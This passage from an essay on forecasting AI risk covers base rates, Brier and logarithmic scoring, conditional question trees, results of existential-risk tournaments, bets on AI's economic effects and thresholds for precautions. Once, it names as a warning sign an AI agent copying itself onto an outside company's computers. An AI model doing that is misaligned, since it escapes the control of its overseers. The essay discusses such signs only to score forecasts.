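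Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the chance of an event falling within someone's lifetime depends on how such events are spread. Asteroids strike at random through the years, so 0.03 percent is right for the largest strike in human history. Great playwrights are spread across everyone who has ever lived, about 7 percent of whom are alive now. Inventions are spread over technical progress, which has been very fast lately. Measured by proportional growth in the world economy, about 20 percent of all progress has happened since deBoer was born. Alexander estimates a 15 percent chance that the most important invention so far fell within deBoer's life.

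As a check, he notes that the closest humanity has come to destroying itself was probably in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. On deBoer's reasoning, it is a remarkable coincidence that this happened in deBoer's lifetime, but the timing is unsurprising if weapons able to destroy civilisation are recent.

From there Alexander reaches a 30 percent chance of a change as large as the farming or industrial revolution within a lifetime, because there have been two such changes and each had a 15 percent chance of falling within one. That step is shaky because placing two past events at random along the line of progress shows where they would probably fall, but not whether a third is coming. He sees a similar gap in his estimate of about 7 percent for an apocalypse and says he isn't sure how to close it.

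Their dispute repeats the problem of counting scares, except that the units are now years, people or inventions. In *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019), Ćirković and the astrophysicist Amedeo Balbi complain that scientists often assume the present is typical without saying what it is supposed to be typical of. The paper is about cosmology and the search for life, but the complaint applies well to deBoer.

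Alexander and deBoer are also arguing only about a starting estimate, which ordinary evidence can quickly outweigh. Alexander's example is that few people are born in Los Angeles, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard those low odds. One of deBoer's readers compared his reasoning to citing airliners' safety record after a wing has come off. DeBoer does offer some evidence about the present, saying that growth and invention have slowed since about 1970 and that the iPhone matters far less than plumbing or electricity did. That is a better argument against AI forecasts than his arithmetic, and growth figures over the next few years will test it.

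## How should forecasters state, score and act on warnings after false alarms?

A useful warning includes a date, a probability and a measure that both believers and sceptics accept. Forecasters can score such warnings within a few years, even when the disaster itself is rare, if they also predict what will happen along the way. Whether to take precautions is a separate question, and they are often worth taking even against dangers that will probably never materialise.

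### Can a 10 percent warning be wrong?

Mueller writes that if humanity is still here in ten years, few people will notice, and anyone who gave AI a 10 percent chance of ending humanity can claim to have been 90 percent right. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had given roughly that figure days earlier. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

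Mueller is right that such a forecaster risks very little. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and a sceptic puts it at 1 percent. Ten years without extinction would favour the sceptic by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and the pessimist gave it 90 percent. Someone who found the two forecasts equally believable in 2026 should, in 2036, give the sceptic's about a 52 percent chance of being right. Humanity would have to survive about 25 independent dangers of this kind for the odds to reach ten to one, because 1.1 to the 25th power is about 10.8.

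A forecaster who gives an event a 10 percent chance is not "90 percent right" when it doesn't happen. In 2036 the pessimist could honestly say only that the sceptic had done slightly better. Mueller's position is no easier to check, because he calls the fear "extravagant" without giving a number.

The probability estimates may not deserve much trust either. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The highest estimate Axios collected is 99.99 percent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

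Vague words are worse than numbers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, says in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. He thinks well-known experts avoid numbers because they have status to lose and little to gain. Ben Landau-Taylor complains in Palladium that the most careful prophets of doom speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody publicly proves them wrong. The Triple Revolution committee's phrase "in coming years" made its warning similarly hard to disprove.

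### Scoring what comes before the disaster

Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone by 2036 should also have views about 2028, and other people can check those. The usual tool is the Brier score. In the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give, the penalty on a yes-or-no question is

2 × (1 − f)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. If humanity survives the decade, the pessimist scores 0.02 and the sceptic 0.0002. Both scores look excellent, which is Mueller's complaint in another form.

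Suppose the pessimist and the sceptic name twenty warning signs that might appear in the next three years, such as an AI agent copying itself onto an outside company's computers. The pessimist gives each sign a 30 percent chance and the sceptic gives each 5 percent.

| | Pessimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each sign that appears | 0.98 | 1.805 |
| Penalty for each sign that does not | 0.18 | 0.005 |
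| Average if 6 of the 20 appear | 0.42 | 0.545 |
| Average if 1 of the 20 appears | 0.22 | 0.095 |

If the signs are independent, seeing six of them favours the pessimist's probabilities by about 650 to 1, and seeing only one favours the sceptic's by about 55 to 1. Forecasters would learn far more from three years of tracking these signs than from a decade of waiting for extinction. The true odds would be less lopsided, because real signs are not independent and one leap in AI could bring several at once. The forecaster who was right about the signs could also still be wrong about extinction.

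The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 10 percent expects a penalty of 0.18 for saying so, 0.20 for saying zero and 0.26 for saying 30 percent. The gap between 0.18 and 0.20 is small, so the rule barely discourages people from calling a rare disaster impossible. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer a logarithmic score for such dangers. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen gets minus infinity and can never recover.

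Forecasters have to name the warning signs in advance, or almost any incident will seem to confirm what they already thought. Karger and colleagues want signs that are strongly linked to the disaster but only weakly linked to each other, because two signs that always appear together give no more evidence than one.

They also suggest arranging the questions in a conditional tree, in which forecasters give the probability of each event given the events before it. In their invented example, AI has an even chance of becoming strong at software engineering by 2030. If it does, the world economy has a 45 percent chance of growing by more than 15 percent a year by 2045. An AI catastrophe by 2070 then has a 20 percent chance with that growth and an 8 percent chance without it, so the chance of catastrophe if AI becomes strong at software engineering is 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.08, or about 13 percent.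 If AI does not, the chance is about 1 percent. A forecaster who starts at about 7 percent will therefore learn a lot by 2030. In their example of a bad tree, the first question is whether the Red Sox will win baseball's World Series, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9 percent either way.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and collected 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then judged how much each answer would shift their own estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. By their judgment, questions due by 2030 would shift it about nine times as much as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The panel was small and reported only how its members expected to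 react, but the result suggests that most public questions about AI have little to do with what frightens people.

### What forecasting tournaments have found

The largest test so far is the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI and pandemics. The median AI specialist gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent, estimates that the economist Ezra Karger discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Humanity's survival to 2101 would be only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the specialists'.

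Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides had four months to persuade each other, and that the organisers paid people to share their best arguments. Neither side changed the other's views much. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because any embarrassing result was decades away. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits the explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

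By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Four of the questions were about AI.

| Result | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH competition problems | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
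| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

Everyone underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' probabilities, but this greatly overstates the evidence, because a single fact, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, decided all four questions. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

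Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts usually were, but it did not clearly beat the trend. Extending a trend works best when nothing interrupts it, as in the 1960s, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics used this method and was more accurate than RAND's experts.

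Disappointingly, people's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run extinction risk. The record so far therefore gives no reason to prefer the good short-term forecasters' figures for 2100 to those of the bad ones. The next batch of questions can be scored in 2030.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of AI forecasts for 2025 in which the team behind *AI 2027* did rather well. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Thomas Larsen came 16th of 413 forecasters and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, although both expected faster progress than occurred on a test of AI research skills. The project listed only staff who agreed to publish their names, which may make the team's results look better than they were. This short-term record is a reason to take the team's next few dated predictions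 seriously, but it is little evidence about whether the ending of their scenario is right.

A forecast with a single deadline also gives little information about when the forecaster expects the event to happen. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. The Brier penalty is 0.32 if that happens in time and 0.72 if it does not. A solution in the first year would receive the same 0.32 as one in 2039, although the earlier solution would suggest that the experts had been much too cautious. Giving a probability for each of several years would provide much more information about the forecaster's expected timing.

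Landau-Taylor cites Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock as showing that predictions of events like the arrival of superintelligent AI are uninformative, but they did not go that far. They expected accuracy to fall towards chance as the horizon lengthens, quickly at first and then more slowly. But a forecast for next week is useless if governments need years to respond. They multiplied curves for accuracy and usable warning time, which they admit are guesswork, and found that forecasts would be most useful 5 to 10 years ahead if accuracy faded fast and 20 to 40 years ahead if it faded slowly. They argued that poor long-range accuracy would not be a reason to give up on forecasting tournaments, because governments can act on short-range forecasts and adjust as new ones arrive.

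For questions about the distant future, Karger and colleagues propose a substitute for scoring against outcomes, called reciprocal scoring. Two teams of good forecasters work separately, and each tries to predict the other's median answer. The teams learn their scores within days, even on questions about 2100, so they have a reason to think carefully. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the obvious weakness, which is that both teams may share the same mistake. In 1957, two teams of leading AI researchers might well have agreed, wrongly, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

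Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' single-number estimates of a quantity are sometimes wrong by enormous amounts, and that averaging more of them may not bring the answer closer to the truth. Medians are less affected by a few extreme estimates, and the 0 to 100 percent scale limits errors in probabilities. For quantities such as jobs lost, though, forecasters should give a range.

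### A 1964 prediction, rewritten

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution predicted that there would be no significant job creation in the private sector in coming years if computers proved particularly effective in certain service industries. The committee could have put it like this:

> There is a 70 percent chance that private payrolls outside farming will grow by fewer than 1 million people from 1964 to 1969, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual count.

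Each change removes a way to excuse a failed forecast. The date replaces "coming years". The payroll count replaces the committee's own measure, jobs that industry had created "through its own efforts", which nobody else could have calculated. A threshold of 1 million is fair to the committee, because by its figures the private sector had added at most about 2 million jobs in the five years to 1962, even with the help of government orders. The restated forecast drops the condition about service industries, because the 70 percent probability already allows for the chance that computers would do less there than expected. The committee gave no probability, but it wrote "will", so 70 percent is lenient.

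The forecast also needs a rule for averted harm, which the committee could have built from its own estimate that each $1 billion a year of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs:

> If Congress adopts our programme by 1966, we will subtract 200,000 jobs from the increase for every $1 billion a year it spends. If fewer than 1 million jobs remain, the programme averted the harm; otherwise, the warning was a false alarm.

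Private payrolls grew by about 9 million, so the forecast's Brier penalty is 0.98, compared with 0.02 for someone who had given the predicted outcome a 10 percent chance. Congress did not adopt the programme, so the committee could not have claimed that the programme averted the harm. Under the rule, the programme would have had to spend more than $40 billion a year to bring the 9 million below 1 million, about twenty times the minimum the committee proposed for public works. Military spending was roughly $28 billion a year higher in 1969 than in 1964, so counting the Vietnam War as a jobs programme would account for about 5.6 million jobs by the committee's ratio and still leave growth of more than 3 million.

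The rule only prevents the committee from choosing an excuse after seeing the result. It does not establish what would have happened without the spending, since the ratio was itself a guess. A check after one year would also have helped, because total employment grew by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, which was already evidence against the forecast.

### Bets on AI and the economy

Some people now put money on their forecasts. In February 2026 deBoer offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. According to Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer chose economic statistics because people can later redefine vague terms such as "the Singularity". The bet has 17 conditions, and deBoer loses if any one fails. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18 percent, and at least 68 percent of people aged 25 to 54 must be in the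 labour force.

Dates and official measures make the bet easy to score, but it tests an extreme claim. American unemployment has not reached 18 percent since the Depression. If it rose to 17 percent, Dario Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent would have come true, yet deBoer would still meet the bet's unemployment condition. A win for deBoer would therefore not count against Amodei's forecast or the possibility of milder job losses.

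DeBoer's weakest condition is probably the one requiring that no occupational category in the official statistics lose half its jobs. The LessWrong user zeshen sided with deBoer on every quoted condition except that one, because some categories are very small. One of deBoer's readers asked how often a category had previously halved within three years, which nobody seemed to know, and another suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs. Without that base rate, an ordinary slump in a tiny occupation could decide a bet about AI.

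In February, traders on the prediction website Manifold, who mostly use play money, gave deBoer a 61 percent chance of winning the bet if Alexander had accepted it (Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* sets out the terms). On a related Manifold market, traders priced the conditions separately, at 86 percent for national output, 78 percent for productivity, 71 percent for the occupational categories and 85 percent for each of two others. Multiplying the five probabilities gives only about 34 percent, so the traders evidently expected the conditions to fail together if they failed at all. That is reasonable if one powerful technology would cause every failure.

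The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written widely about AI risk, have made a longer bet. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000. Caplan judges whether he has lost. Karnofsky's side is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of winning above one in six. Quadrupling in twenty years takes growth of about 7 percent a year, and Karnofsky thinks his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period. But he would win after either a boom or a collapse, so the payment alone would not show whether the hopes or the fears about AI had been right.

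Nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction, so Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky in advance. He gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still alive on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, so someone who needed cash might accept it without fearing extinction.

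The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon bet on a more moderate question. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from 2020 to 2029. He told Fortune (2026) that he estimated growth of about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, but wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the improvement mostly to firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. If that is right, Brynjolfsson could win the bet even if he is wrong about AI's effect on productivity.

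Some of deBoer's readers thought bets turn into arguments over definitions. Others replied that a bet makes people write down what they are predicting and lets everyone see later who was right. Arguing over definitions is useful if it happens before the bet begins, and the size of the stake matters little.

### When a small chance is enough

A low probability can still justify a precaution. If the precaution costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100, it pays whenever the chance of the loss is above 2 percent. In general, it is worth taking when

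probability × loss prevented > cost.

Suppose officials take fifty such precautions against separate dangers, each with a 5 percent chance of happening. They spend 100 and prevent 2.5 losses on average, worth 250 in total. About 47 or 48 of the warnings turn out to be unnecessary, but the officials were right to act on all of them. LeClerc's students faced the same trade-off when they decided whether to salt the roads.

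People who argue about AI risk often don't separate how likely the risk is from whether to act on it, though new evidence can settle only the first question. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* says that when philosophers dismiss the risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the chance is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. One reader's reply to the same post, under its other title, *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, does separate these questions, objecting first to the probability and then to the conclusion.

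Mixing the probability of a harm with its stakes tempts forecasters to exaggerate. Some scholars argue that scoring rules should penalize underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, because underestimates are the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasts should be unbiased, and that the difference in stakes should be taken into account afterward, when decisions are made. They write that if politicians ignore every risk below 1 percent, researchers should educate the politicians rather than raise the number. Once people learn that experts inflate some probabilities, they will also discount the ones that aren't inflated.

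One problem with the simple threshold is that costs add up. A government that pays 2 against each of a thousand dangers has spent 2,000, and it may run out of money before it reaches the worst of them. It therefore has to compare precautions with each other, as well as with doing nothing. Karger and colleagues imagine three policies that cut a risk by 1, 2 and 5 percent and cost $1 million, $100 million and $1 billion. The cheapest gives the most protection per dollar, but a government with $100 million set aside for this risk should choose the second. Another problem is that some precautions do harm, as Hinton's advice about radiologists would have done.

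The loss figure is easy to inflate. If someone raises it from 100 to 10,000, the threshold falls from 2 percent to 0.02 percent, and if the loss is infinite, any chance of it justifies any precaution. The person who wants the precaution often supplies the figure, and when the loss is human extinction there is no agreed value to check it against. Estimates of tiny probabilities are also unreliable. Karger and colleagues note that people give a remote danger too much weight when a question draws attention to it and often ignore it otherwise. Anyone using the threshold should calculate it for several loss figures and see whether the decision changes. They should also apply the same figure to rival dangers, such as pandemics.

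Precautions seldom remove a danger completely. If a limit on AI training costs 2 and would prevent only a tenth of a loss of 100, it is worth its cost only if the chance of that loss is above 20 percent. If it would prevent the whole loss, a chance above 2 percent would be enough. People who argue for costly action on AI often say much more about the size of the catastrophe than about how much of the risk a particular law would remove.

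Repeated alarms may reduce trust, and forecasters should count that harm when deciding whether to warn. In the seasonal forecast game, players with a history of false alarms offered about 8 percent less for protection after the next warning. If an unnecessary alarm does harm worth 1 through lost attention, on top of the 2 spent on the precaution, the threshold in the example rises from 2 percent to about 3 percent. With that modest increase, most warnings that were worth issuing before would still be worth issuing. The harm could be much greater after conspicuous waste like France's flu vaccines. Warners can limit it by asking first for cheap steps that are easy to reverse, such as better monitoring, and by saying beforehand which signs would justify asking for more.
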